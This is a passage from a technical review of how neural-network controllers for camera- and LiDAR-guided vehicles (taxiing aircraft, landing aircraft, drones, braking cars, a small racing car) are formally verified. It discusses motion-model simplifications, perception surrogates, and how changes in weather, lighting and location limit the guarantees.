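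The other missing variables have similar effects. If luggage lowers the camera by 5 centimetres, the same program estimates a distance of 20 metres as 20.7. On the taxiing aircraft, whose camera is mounted on a wing, one degree of roll tilts every line in the image by one degree, and the network might output the wrong offset or heading as a result.

### A landing aircraft and a drone

Two other studies chose different variables. In NNLander-VeriF, Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe a landing aircraft by its pitch and its position in three dimensions. In their worked example they also keep it lined up with the runway, which leaves three variables, namely distance along the runway, altitude and pitch. The aircraft flies at a constant 25 metres per second, and the controller sets the rate at which the pitch changes. At each step of τ = 0.1 seconds,

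distance ← distance + 25τ cos θ

altitude ← altitude + 25τ sin θ

θ ← θ + uτ

where θ is the pitch and u is the controller's output.

Because pitch (θ) is a state variable, the modelled image shifts correctly when the nose moves. But the model uses θ for both the direction of the camera and the direction of travel. A real aircraft on its landing approach usually descends with its nose several degrees above its flight path, because the wings must meet the air at an angle to produce enough lift. A real aircraft following the modelled path would therefore record a different image from the modelled one. Santa Cruz and Shoukry leave wind and other disturbances to future work.

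*Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* (Habeeb, Deka and colleagues) also uses three variables to model a road-following drone, but they are the coordinates of its position. The controller sets the velocity directly, so the modelled drone can change direction instantly. On a "turn left" command, it moves forwards at 30° to the left while its camera keeps pointing straight ahead.

A real quadcopter has to tilt before it can accelerate. To accelerate at 1 m/s², it tilts forwards by about 6°. With the focal length and picture size that Habeeb and colleagues use, this tilt shifts the scene by about 9 of the picture's 49 rows, unless the drone stabilises its camera. Their experiments keep the orientation fixed. They explain that a changing orientation would require six state variables, three for position and three for angles, and outline how to extend their method.

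### The cost of another variable

A simple model is easier to set up. *BayesRace* (2020) notes that the kinematic bicycle model needs only two easily measured lengths, while a dynamic model requires tests of the tyres, the drivetrain and the friction. But *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) says that paths planned with simple models can be impossible to drive, or overcautious because of the large safety margins added to make up for the forces the model leaves out.

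The number of variables matters more for verification, because the number of cells grows exponentially with it. The table shows how the number of cells and the computing time grow, assuming 128 intervals per variable, as in the taxiing proof, and one second per cell.

| State variables | Cells | Time at one second per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16,384 | 4.6 hours |
| 3 | 2.1 million | 24 days |
| 4 | 268 million | 8.5 years |
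| 6 | 4.4 trillion | 139,000 years |

Many computers can share the work, but even a million would need about seven weeks for six variables. Santa Cruz and Shoukry used a coarser grid of 16 intervals for each of three variables, or 4,096 cells. Checking the network took 76 seconds per cell on average, so the whole grid would take three and a half days on that basis. Adding a fourth variable, such as sideways offset, would raise this to eight weeks.

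Verifiers can avoid much of this work by starting with large cells and splitting only those for which the proof fails. How they split a cell matters, because halving a four-variable cell along every variable produces 16 smaller cells, while halving it along one variable produces two.

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons a cell can remain undecided. If the cell contains both good and bad starting states, the method cuts it near the predicted boundary between them. If all its states behave alike but the computed reachable sets are too wide to prove it, the method simulates the system from the centre of each half for every possible cut, then chooses the cut for which the controller's actions differ most between the halves.

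CartPole is a standard control problem in which a cart must balance a pole. Its four state variables are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. In a test with 800 seconds of computing time, the method left 8% of the initial set undecided, compared with 22% for cutting along every variable. It called the verifier fewer than 12,000 times, whereas a uniform grid at the finest width allowed would have had 16.8 million cells.

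This reduces the exponential growth but does not remove it, and the variable to split must be chosen carefully. On the same problem, a rule from earlier work based only on the controller's immediate response left 86% undecided. It never split the cart's speed, which cannot be seen in a single image but affects all later ones.

Geng and colleagues also measured where the excess width of the reachable sets comes from. Across their four test problems, the surrogate and controller together accounted for 67 to 78% of it on average, and the equations of motion for the rest. More complicated equations with the same number of variables may therefore add fairly little excess width, although the equations in these tests were simple.

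### Adding the missing behaviour as a range

A simple model can satisfy the motion premise without detailed dynamics if its equations include a margin, such as a bounded disturbance at every step. For the taxiing aircraft, allowing for wind to push it up to 5 centimetres per second to either side makes the box of possible next positions 10 centimetres wider after one second. The cells are 17 centimetres wide, so many boxes will now overlap an extra column of cells, and the widening repeats at every step. The new model is conservative because it includes winds that change direction every second in whatever way is worst for the aircraft. It also covers steady winds, tyre slip and small errors in the equations, as long as their combined effect stays within the allowance. Engineers usually choose the allowance by fitting it to recorded data.

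For quantities that are unknown but constant, such as the wear of a brake, a per-step disturbance is wasteful, because it lets the brake wear out and recover from one step to the next. Geng and colleagues instead treat such quantities as extra state variables that never change. In their version of the braking problem, the braking command produces a deceleration of

k·u + a₀

where u is the command, the brake gain k lies anywhere between 8 and 10 metres per second squared, and the base deceleration a₀ lies between 0.3 and 0.55. The ranges stand for uncertain road friction and brake wear. The car starts 6 to 8 metres from a stationary vehicle at 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and must stop without touching it but no more than 3.5 metres short of it. From 6.4 metres per second at full braking, it needs about 1.9 metres to stop with the strongest brakes in the range and 2.5 metres with the weakest.

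The two ranges increase the number of variables from two to four. After 800 seconds, the method of Geng and colleagues left 56% of the initial set undecided, while cutting along every variable left 81% undecided. Geng's method made more than half its cuts along the two brake variables, even though neither is visible to the camera. In simulations, about 80% of randomly chosen initial states met the requirement, so many of the undecided states probably meet it too.

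The guarantee also holds only within these ranges. Even a brake gain of 8 requires a μ of about 0.8, so the ranges cover variation among dry roads but exclude the wet road on which the original model overestimated the braking. Extending the range of k down to 4 would include that road but triple the range's width, and many of the starts would no longer meet the requirement because the car would actually stop too late.

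### A verified controller on a real car

The calculations above show how a motion model could go wrong, and an experiment by Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tests a simple one in practice. In *Case Study*, they verified controllers for a small racing car, the F1/10, and then used them to drive the real car. The car in this study used LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, and had no camera, so the experiment provides little evidence about cameras.

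The car drove through a hallway with a right-angled turn. Its kinematic bicycle model has four state variables, two for position and one each for speed and heading. Ivanov and colleagues kept the throttle constant, which limited the car to about 2.4 metres per second, and cited a textbook rule that such models are reasonably accurate below 5 metres per second. They also set the angle between the car's heading and its centre of mass's direction of motion to zero, because most verification tools could not handle the formula for that angle. At the full steering angle of 15°, the formula gives an angle of almost 8°, but they saw no significant loss of accuracy in the model's predictions.

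Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 neural networks in simulation to steer the car using 21 laser beams. They then tried to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip, would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for 7 seconds. The verifier proved this for seven of the networks. For the other five, the verifier crashed or ran out of time, which does not mean that those networks were unsafe. The verifier checked the starting strip in small pieces, and for two of the seven networks it succeeded only after the researchers reduced the pieces from 0.5 to 0.2 centimetres.

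Each network then drove the real car ten times in a hallway with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten times in the same hallway without the covers. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, a weaker requirement than the 0.3-metre margin in the proof.

| Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 verified with 0.5 cm pieces | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
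| 2 verified with 0.2 cm pieces | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 5 not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| All 12 | 109 of 120 | 76 of 120 |

Ivanov and colleagues traced the crashes to the LiDAR. When a beam bounces off a shiny surface and does not return, the sensor registers nothing in that direction, so a wall can look like an open passage. Some of these faults occurred even with the surfaces covered. When the researchers removed five beams near the turn in simulation, the car crashed in much the same way. One of the verified networks was safe in none of its ten runs with the surfaces uncovered and in only 24% of these simulations.

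The transfer argument's premise about the sensor, the counterpart of the image premise, failed. Nothing in the results suggests that the motion model was at fault. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), a follow-up study with the same kind of car, therefore concentrated on the sensor, adding LiDAR noise learned from real data and a filter to remove it.

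In the covered hallway, the verified networks were safe in 91% of runs and the others in 90%, so a successful proof did not distinguish safer networks from less safe ones. These figures support a weaker claim than Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour. The difficulty of the proof may be more informative. The two networks whose proofs needed smaller pieces were more sensitive to small changes in their input and performed very badly when beams were missing. However, both were trained with a different method from the five that passed more easily, which could explain the difference just as well.

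The motion model performed well, but it was also tested only under a narrow range of conditions. The car can reach 40 miles per hour, over seven times the speed in the experiment. Even at 2.4 metres per second, such a small car at full steering has a sideways acceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared, so staying within the 0.5μg limit would require a μ of 0.7. The experiment supports a kinematic model for slow driving on a floor with good grip, conditions roughly like those of an aircraft taxiing on dry pavement, but not for an emergency stop from motorway speed.

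## Replacing the camera with a geometric model or a learned image generator

The racing car crashed because its sensor sent readings that the model did not contain. In a camera-driven vehicle, the perception surrogate determines which readings the model contains. Write G(s) for the set of images that the surrogate can produce for state s, C for the controller, and I for the image that the real camera records in that state. The image premise then says

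C(I) ∈ { C(J) : J ∈ G(s) }

If G(s) contains the real image, the premise holds for every controller. If it does not, some other image in G(s) may still lead to the same action, but an engineer has to show this separately for each controller. Verifiers add a little slack because they bound the actions over a whole cell, and the real action only has to lie within those bounds. This slack shrinks as cells get smaller and verifiers get better, so nobody should rely on it.

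### Drawing the scene from its geometry

Santa Cruz and Shoukry object that researchers have only tested learned surrogates on samples, with no formal guarantee that the surrogates model the camera. They derive their own surrogate from the laws of perspective. They reduce the scene to the two long edges of a runway, 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. An ideal pinhole camera records these as a 16-by-16 image in which a pixel is 1 if an edge passes through it and 0 otherwise.

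To give this camera to a network verifier, they had to write it as a ReLU network, which can only compute functions made of flat pieces. Perspective is not such a function, because it divides by distance. They therefore describe the aircraft by where the ends of a runway edge appear in the image, which moves the division into a change of coordinates outside the network. What remains is a test of whether two line segments cross. Let P and Q be the ends of the runway edge in the image, and A and B the ends of one side of a pixel. The expression

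Px(Ay − By) + Py(Bx − Ax) + AxBy − AyBx

is positive if P lies on one side of the line through A and B, and negative if it lies on the other. The segments cross if P and Q are on opposite sides of the line AB, and A and B are on opposite sides of the line PQ. Since A and B never change for a given pixel, the expression is linear in the coordinates of P. The test for A and B also needs the product term PxQy − PyQx, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry supply as an extra coordinate. Two numbers a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| = |a| + |b|, and a pair of ReLUs can compute an absolute value. The camera takes 68 ReLUs per pixel for each runway edge, about 35,000 in all, and every weight comes from the geometry instead of from training.

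The resulting proof covers one image for each state, a picture of two lines on an empty background. It leaves out the painted markings, the grass and any other aircraft, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that it cannot represent noise in the image. Real cameras don't produce such pictures, so a real aircraft would need another program to extract the two lines from each photograph. Whether the proof's assumption about images held would depend on how well that program worked.

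Habeeb and colleagues allow richer scenes. They build the road, the trees and everything else from up to 286 coloured triangles, then render the scene with a standard computer-graphics procedure as a 49-by-49-pixel colour image. A small movement of the camera often leaves the image exactly the same, because the renderer snaps each corner of a triangle to the pixel in which it falls, and the image changes only when some corner moves into another pixel. They therefore divide space into regions from which the camera records identical images. Within a region the network receives the same input and gives the same command, so they can run it once per region without analysing its inner workings.

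The regions are small. One pixel of the camera covers about 15 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, so a corner that far away moves to a different pixel once the drone has moved at most 15 centimetres sideways. With a hundred corners, some corner changes pixel every millimetre or two. In most of the scenes with more than 60 edges, the basic algorithm either found a collision or was still running after 30 minutes. A version that groups regions with the same command did finish.

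The snapping is also a property of the renderer. In a real camera, each pixel collects light over its whole area, so its brightness changes gradually as an edge moves across it. The set of images in the proof is therefore exact for the synthetic scene but approximate for any real one. Habeeb and colleagues suggest building triangle models of real test tracks with existing methods for reconstructing streets and buildings. They also cite a track study by Fremont and colleagues with an encouraging result: 93.3% of the behaviours that were safe in simulation were also safe on the real track, though about one in fifteen were not.

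In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues replaced the identical images with interval images. An interval image stores the lowest and highest red, green and blue values for each pixel. It contains every picture the camera could record from a region of space, along with many it could not. For example, if a tree trunk covers either the left or the right of two neighbouring pixels, depending on the camera's position, the interval image includes pictures in which the trunk covers both or neither. This over-approximation is conservative, and it let them handle scenes with tens of thousands of edges. It does not protect against changes in the scene itself. If a pixel has the same colour in every view from a region, the tightest possible interval has no width and would exclude that pixel's colour on a slightly darker afternoon.

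Whether real images follow such geometry has to be measured. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) compared a geometric model of a road sign with images from a real camera that records changes in brightness. After they averaged the frames, reduced them to black and white and removed small specks, the sign's corners were within about 3 pixels of where the model put them at 640 by 480 pixels, and within 1 pixel at low resolution. Their method estimates the camera's position from one image, without a closed loop. It allows a stated number of pixels to differ from the model in any pattern and adds a corresponding amount to the guaranteed error bound, which closed-loop proofs could also do.

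Such a budget has to be large, since shifting a 600-pixel outline by 3 pixels can change 1,800 pixels. Santa Cruz and colleagues note that a large object in front of the sign, or a change in the overall lighting, would exceed it. The budget also rests on images taken at a limited number of positions, so the objection that people have only tested learned surrogates on samples also applies to how well a geometric model matches the real camera.

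### Generators with latent variables

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz and colleagues replace the camera with a generator that can produce many runway images for the same offset and heading. Varying its two latent variables over their ranges gives a continuous family of images, and the proof covers all of them. For example, some show a dash of the centre line close to the aircraft, and others show the gap between two dashes.

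This family is a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel. Brightening one pixel of a generated image very slightly will almost certainly move it off the surface. Katz and colleagues accept that the generator is unlikely to reproduce even its training images exactly. G(s) therefore almost never contains the real image, and the premise depends on whether the controller acts the same way on a generated image as on the real one.

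They measured how close the generator comes with a form of recall, a standard way to judge generators. For each training image o with state s, they computed the distance to the nearest image that the generator can produce for that state:

r = min over z of ‖ G(z, s) − o ‖

Here G(z, s) is the single image generated from latent values z, and the distance is Euclidean (the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences). A verification tool searched the whole latent range for the minimum distance, r. Recall at a chosen distance is the share of training images with r below that distance. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1, as does changing all 128 pixels by about 9% of the full brightness range. The actual errors mostly looked more like the second case, spread across the image.

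The measure works well for comparing generators. Katz and colleagues trained two simplified networks, one to copy the original generator and one to fool the discriminator directly. The second learned to produce only images of the gaps between dashes. Its distances were clearly larger, and the researchers used the first network in the proof.

A small average distance is much weaker evidence for the image premise, because the premise has to hold at every step and an average does not show how far off the worst image is. In the worst case for the chosen generator, the line at the edge of the runway was at a slightly wrong angle, and a control network might use that angle to estimate the aircraft's heading. The distances were also measured on the generator's training images, so they may be smaller than they would be for new images.

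Even a small distance for every possible image would not be enough, because the same distance in pixels can have very different effects on the steering. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network estimates the offset as a weighted sum of the 128 pixels, with each weight either +0.3 or −0.3 metres. Turning one white pixel black changes the estimate by 0.3 metres and the steering angle by 0.2°. Spreading the same distance over all the pixels, making each a little brighter or darker according to the sign of its weight, changes the estimate by 3.4 metres and the steering angle by 2.5°. The disturbances that Julian and colleagues found, which sent the simulated Cessna off the runway, relied on this kind of sensitivity.

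Katz and colleagues also made comparisons more relevant to the controller. They plotted the network's estimates for simulator images and generated ones, and found errors of similar size and spread. They then simulated nine runs with each kind of image, and the paths looked alike. But two sets of estimates can have the same spread even if the estimates for individual states differ, and nine runs visit few of the states that the proof covers.

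If someone could establish that every real image lies within some distance r of a generated one, a verifier could cover all real images by including every picture within r of a generated one. Katz and colleagues mention combining the generator with added noise as future work. However, this could greatly widen the range of possible steering commands. In the example above, a distance of 1 would widen the steering range by 2.5° in each direction, while an aircraft 5 metres off the line needs a correction of only 3.7°.

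The proof also covers less than the generator can produce. In training, each latent variable ranged from −1 to 1. After their first verification results, Katz and colleagues cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8 because values near the ends often produced images with artefacts. This removes 36% of the pairs of latent values. The cut removes only surplus behaviour if no real image makes the controller behave as it does on the discarded images. They report that the cut did not significantly worsen recall, but recall compares pixels, so the cut may still have removed steering angles that real images can cause.

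### One image for each state

Geng and colleagues, in a study first released in December 2025 and revised in November 2026, remove the latent variables. They argue that these variables have no physical meaning, so researchers set wide limits for them and the model includes images that no camera would record. Researchers do not always choose wide limits; the original braking problem used a narrow range. But nobody can say which real images a narrow range leaves out, so that choice is also arbitrary.

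Their surrogate, which they call a deterministic world model, is a network that turns each state into a single grey image of 96 by 96 pixels. As in the image premise, the controller's action on this image has to match its action on the real one, but the pixels do not, because the camera influences the vehicle only through the controller.

They built the idea into the training. The network learns to minimise

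L = L_rec + λ ‖ C(Î) − C(I) ‖²

where I is a recorded image, Î is the generated image for the same state, and C is the controller that they want to verify. The second term, called the control-consistency loss, penalises any difference between the controller's actions on the two images. The first term, L_rec, penalises differences between pixels, with more weight on the pixels that influence the controller. To find those, Geng and colleagues slide a white patch across each image and record how much the action changes when the patch covers a given spot. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and they use 0.1.

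They tested the surrogate on CartPole, on their version of the braking problem, and on two other standard control problems. In MountainCar a weak car has to get up a steep hill, and in Pendulum a motor has to bring a pendulum upright. The table gives the average error in the controller's action on unseen test images, followed by the average deviation of the system's path as a percentage of the range of its state variables. Actions range from 0 to 1 in CartPole and braking, and from −1 to 1 in the other two.

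| Problem | Generator with latent variables | One image per state, L_rec only | One image per state, both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.064 / 5.49% | 0.038 / 0.46% | 0.014 / 0.80% |
| MountainCar | 0.311 / 3.52% | 0.248 / 3.05% | 0.018 / 0.07% |
| Pendulum | 0.020 / 0.13% | 0.018 / 0.12% | 0.013 / 0.08% |
| Braking | 0.123 / 5.26% | 0.026 / 5.28% | 0.025 / 4.45% |

MountainCar is the clearest evidence that similar pixels do not guarantee similar actions. Without the consistency loss, the generated images were slightly closer to the real ones (a mean squared error of 0.0023, compared with 0.0029 with it), but the error in the controller's action was more than 13 times as large. A recall measure based on pixel distance would have scored the worse surrogate higher.

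The comparison with latent variables is less fair because Geng and colleagues averaged that generator's errors over eight random draws of the latent values. The image premise only needs one value in the permitted range to produce the right action, so a generator can satisfy it despite a large average error. A better test would measure how often the real action lies outside the range of actions that the generator's images produce.

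Braking had the largest deviation, 4.45%, measured from 20 starting states. The "real" car in this comparison was also simulated. At each step, the controller received the recorded image whose distance to the obstacle was closest to the car's current distance, so some of the deviation may come from the recordings rather than the surrogate. In a separate comparison with the same λ, Geng and colleagues report 3.65%.

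Errors of this size can decide whether a car stops in time. With the nominal brakes, an error of 0.025 in the command changes the deceleration by up to about 0.23 metres per second squared. A modelled car that brakes from 6.4 metres per second at a steady 4.1 metres per second squared stops after 5.0 metres. If the real controller always brakes more weakly by the average error, the car needs 5.3 metres. A proof that the modelled car stops 20 centimetres short of an obstacle would then not hold for the real car. In practice, some errors are larger than average, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

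### Fitting the controller instead of the camera

When λ, the weight on the consistency loss, is large, image accuracy has almost no influence on training, and the surrogate "fits the given controller rather than the camera", as Geng and colleagues put it. At λ = 100, the pixel errors were roughly three to eleven times as large as with no consistency loss, but the paths were about as accurate.

This is less of a problem for a proof about one fixed controller, since the premise covers only that controller. But engineers have to check the surrogate again whenever they retrain the network, even if the camera and the road have not changed. A surrogate that reproduces the images could be used with several controllers.

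A more serious problem is that training matches the actions only at sampled states, and only on average. With one image per state, the premise requires the real and modelled actions to be equal at every state, to within the verifier's slack. The measured errors show that they are not. An engineer could add a margin to each modelled action, but the margin would have to cover the largest error, and Geng and colleagues report the average. They state that their certificates apply only to the surrogate loop, and they leave a statistical bound on the difference between the surrogate and real loops to future work.

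The surrogate also removes any variation among real images of the same state. Geng and colleagues assume there is none, because they define the camera as a function of the state. This is reasonable for the three standard control problems, where a simple drawing program produces the image from the position of a cart, car or pendulum. On a road, a controller may brake by different amounts for two images taken at the same distance and speed, and a surrogate that produces one image per state can reproduce at most one of the two actions. The tests included little or no such variation, so they cannot show how much removing it would matter. Geng and colleagues expect difficulties with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

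This affects how to interpret their strongest result. Replacing the generator that has latent variables with their own made the verifier's bounds on the safety margin between 1.9 and 69 times narrower. Some of the excess width surely came from images that no camera would record, and removing those images has no downside. But a surrogate that showed the same blank picture in every state would also give narrow bounds. Narrow bounds make a proof easier to find, but only a comparison with real actions can show whether the surrogate omits behaviour that the vehicle can exhibit.

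### The comparison with pixel noise

Katz and colleagues defend surrogates by comparing them with the usual way of verifying image networks, which is to check that the output stays nearly the same when every pixel of a given image may change by a small amount. They point out that this captures noise but misses meaningful changes, such as different lighting or skid marks. A skid mark may darken a few pixels by half the brightness range, so a proof that allows changes of only 3% does not cover it. Raising the limit to 50% would cover the skid mark, but also an entirely grey image and countless patterns that look nothing like a runway, and no useful controller would pass.

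A surrogate avoids this dilemma because it can include large changes that occur together and exclude meaningless ones. It also supplies images for every state in a cell, whereas a noise test starts from particular photographs. Defenders can add that the generator and the latent range determine exactly which images the proof covers.

A surrogate does define its set of images exactly, but so does a noise test. It matters more whether people can tell which real situations the set contains. They can with a geometric surrogate, because its images show only two runway edges seen through a particular lens, or one listed collection of triangles. With a generator that produces one image per state, they can at least look at the images. If the surrogate has unlabelled latent variables and no input for rain or the height of the sun, an engineer who wants to know whether the proof covers a wet runway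 at dusk has to photograph one and compare the controller's action with the verified range.

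## One weather, one time of day, one place

Akinwande and colleagues write the surroundings into the safety property itself. They define a set Ξ (the Greek capital xi) that contains every condition the proof should cover. One element ξ of this set might be "sun 10° above the horizon, wet concrete, faded paint, 150 metres along the runway". The property then reads:

for every starting state s(0) in the initial set, every sequence ξ(0), ξ(1), … of conditions in Ξ, and every step k up to the horizon, s(k) lies outside the unsafe set.

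A proof for a set of scenes Ξ also holds for every subset of Ξ, but it may not hold for a larger set. Modelling a single scene is therefore an optimistic shortcut, because the proof covers only one place in one light and leaves out other images that the real camera can record.

### Two hundred metres of runway

The taxiing proof comes close to this extreme. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* uses 10,000 training images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway 04 at Grant County International Airport, rendered in X-Plane 11. The stretch begins about 300 metres down the runway. Katz and colleagues meant the two latent variables to capture the aircraft's position along it, and left other weather and times of day to future work. In effect, Ξ contains positions along those 200 metres, with everything else fixed.

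The fixed image processing widens this set a little. It crops out the sky, so the clouds themselves never appear in the controller's input. It also evens out the average brightness, so if dusk darkened every pixel by the same amount, the network would receive exactly the same input. The processing does not cancel a loss of contrast, a shadow across the pavement or a marking absent from the 200 metres.

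The short stretch also limits how long the guarantee lasts. In the model, the aircraft stays near the centre line indefinitely, but a real aircraft moving at 5 metres per second leaves the 200-metre stretch within 40 seconds. After that, the result applies only if the rest of the runway makes the controller steer in ways that the generated images already cover.

Chakraborty and Bansal's *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that it does. They studied a related network on the same runway and added position along the runway as a third state variable. They rendered an image at every point of a 101 × 101 × 101 grid, recorded the controller's response to each, and computed which starting states would end with the aircraft off the runway. Because they sampled the controller only at grid points, the result is an approximation,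 not a proof.

For starts 110 metres down the runway, the network was less safe in the morning than at 9 p.m. In daylight it mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centre line and steered the aircraft off the edge. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft taxied correctly. At night the marking was too dark to cause this error. For some starts at 190 metres, night was less safe because the network could not detect the centre line. Since neither time of day is less safe for every start, proving safety at one does not establish it at the other.

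If both studies measure distance from the same end of the runway, the misleading marking lies outside the stretch that Katz and colleagues used. Random testing would not have found the failure it causes quickly either, since Chakraborty and Bansal needed an average of 145 simulated runs to hit that failure once.

### The VerifAI taxiing study

Fremont and colleagues varied many more conditions in an earlier study, *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They tested Boeing's version of TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenarios, runs them in a simulator and records how close each comes to breaking a requirement. Boeing did not tell the testers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they did not know in advance which conditions those images lacked.

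Each scenario had six parameters. Three set the aircraft's starting position and heading, and the others the type of cloud, the amount of rain and the time of day, between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. The aircraft started up to 8 metres from the centre line, up to 30° off course and anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway. It had ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and had to stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

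In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement in 55.2% and left the runway in 9.1%. Fremont and colleagues then repeated the failed runs, replacing the network's image-based estimates with the true offset and heading. All of these runs succeeded, so the control law was sound and all the failures came from the network's estimates.

The testers traced the failures to several causes. In the early morning the light was too dim. Around 1,450 metres down the runway, the aircraft veered off completely where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. It was harder to explain why, at 2 p.m., the network did worse under a clear sky than under dark cloud, although the picture was bright and sharp. The testers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator,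 the erratic afternoon results disappeared.

At 8 a.m. cloud had the opposite effect, and the network did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky. Testing cloud and time of day separately could not have predicted the combined results. The testers had also planned to vary a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it because its effect was negligible.

They then retrained the network on the same number of images, chosen to include a wide range of conditions.

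| Network | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained, conditions drawn at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained, conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained, extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on cloud and time of day, but it did not fully solve the problem at the crossing, where even the last network typically strayed several metres from the line. Fremont and colleagues also tried adding crossing images to a retrained network's training set, but its success rate fell from 82% to 73%.

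These failures are consistent with the taxiing proof, which concerns a different, much smaller network and a looser limit of 10 metres. But they show how much can be left out when Ξ covers only 200 metres in one light. The crossing affected only about 150 of the 2,000 metres, so a surrogate trained on almost any other stretch would not include it.

### Measurements from 2026

The VerifAI study is six years old, and its network was a prototype that Boeing never intended to deploy. Newer controllers can still fail when the weather changes, including on real roads. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) let a network steer a full-size Volkswagen along a 450-metre public street with parked cars and no lane markings. They trained the network on 292,000 images recorded on the same street in autumn and tested it in winter.

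The car completed all three runs in normal conditions and one of three on a wet road. It completed none of the nine runs with mud on the windscreen, raindrops or sun glare, and two of the three glare runs ended in a collision within the first 15% of the route. The researchers then retrained the network using copies of its training images with added artificial effects such as blur, fog and noise. The retrained network completed all twelve runs in the same bad conditions, although the artificial effects did not closely resemble the real ones.

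Three runs per condition on one street cannot give reliable failure rates. But the difference between one success in twelve runs and twelve in twelve is large enough to conclude that a controller can drive well in its usual conditions and fail in ordinary bad weather, and that better training can remove much of the problem. Better training also helps with proofs, because a controller that steers the same way in rain and sunshine satisfies the image premise in rain even if the surrogate contains only sunshine.

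Adding simulated rain to a surrogate does not guarantee that the controller will react as it would to real rain. In an earlier test on a shorter part of the street, Lambertenghi and colleagues inserted artificial raindrops into the live camera images, and the original network completed the run at the highest setting. Real raindrops ended all three of its runs on the full route, though the difference in routes may explain part of this.

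They also checked whether errors on recorded images predict failures on the road. The rank correlation between the average steering error and the failure rate was 0.56, where 1 would mean the same ranking. None of the five combinations of effect and strength with the largest errors was among the five that failed most often. A recording of a well-driven car contains few images from the positions a car drifts into once the steering goes wrong. An engineer who checks the image premise with photographs therefore needs them from across the modelled state space, including places a good driver would avoid.

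*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) compares conditions more systematically. It trains several driving networks in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. Each test lasted 200 steps, or just under seven seconds. The table shows the average drop in success from the training conditions.

| What changed | Average fall in success |
|---|---|
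| Countryside to city | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Countryside to city and day to night | 28.6% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Spring to summer and day to night | 81.0% |

Rain did little harm here, but darkness and a new type of place did a lot. The conditions also interact, as in the VerifAI study. Adding darkness to a city scene did not increase the harm on average, perhaps because street lighting brings out useful edges, but darkness combined with a change of season was very damaging.

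When three conditions changed at once, the success rate of a small network trained from scratch fell from 100% to 49%. Networks that used image features from large pretrained models, such as CLIP and BLIP-2, still succeeded in 85 to 90% of such tests. But the controllers that cope best with new conditions are also among the hardest to verify, because these large models rely on attention, a mechanism that lets a network relate distant parts of an image. Akinwande and colleagues describe efficient verification of attention as an open problem.

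In simulated drone landings, *Visual Marker Search for Autonomous Drone Landing in Diverse Urban Environments* (2026) found that weather and light had only modest effects, which differed between methods. One search method produced more false positives in clear weather, possibly because sunlit surfaces resembled the landing marker. An engineer can therefore find out how much a fixed scene matters only by testing the particular controller.

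### A surrogate that takes the height of the sun as an input

Akinwande and colleagues replace the unlabelled latent variables with ones that stand for physical quantities, so that their ranges form a box of conditions a person can interpret. They call this surrogate a stochastic world model. In the version for colour braking images, the only latent variable is the sun's height, from 0° (on the horizon) to 90° (overhead).

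The network first turns the state into a coarse 4-by-4 grid of features. Three further stages each double the resolution, up to 32 by 32, and a final layer produces the image. The latent variables z enter only near the end, through the operation

h → (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z)

Here h is one channel of the network's features, and γ and β are each a linear function of z plus a constant. The network applies the operation to the last set of features and again to the image. Within each channel, the scaling and shift are the same everywhere in the picture, so the state mostly determines where things appear, and the sun's height determines how bright or prominent they are. Standard bounds exist for the product of γ(z) and h, and ordinary verifiers handle the network's other operations well.

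Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 training frames in 240 braking runs in one town of the CARLA simulator, with a different sun height in each run. They measured image quality by structural similarity, a score that compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 if they are identical.

| Images | Earlier generator (parameters) | World model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 0.849 (232,000) | 0.904 (231,000) |
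| Braking, grey | 0.449 (430,000) | 0.713 (30,000) |
| Braking, colour | 0.489 (3.86 million) | 0.823 (29,000) |

The braking comparison is somewhat biased towards the world models. The test frames came from the same set of recordings as the colour model's training frames, whereas the earlier generators' training images are unpublished and may have looked different. The colour model also received the true sun height for each frame, while the earlier generators had to use the midpoint of their latent ranges. The taxiing comparison is biased towards the earlier generator, which was trained on the test images, yet the world model still scored higher. The improvement is probably real, though smaller than it appears in the braking comparison.

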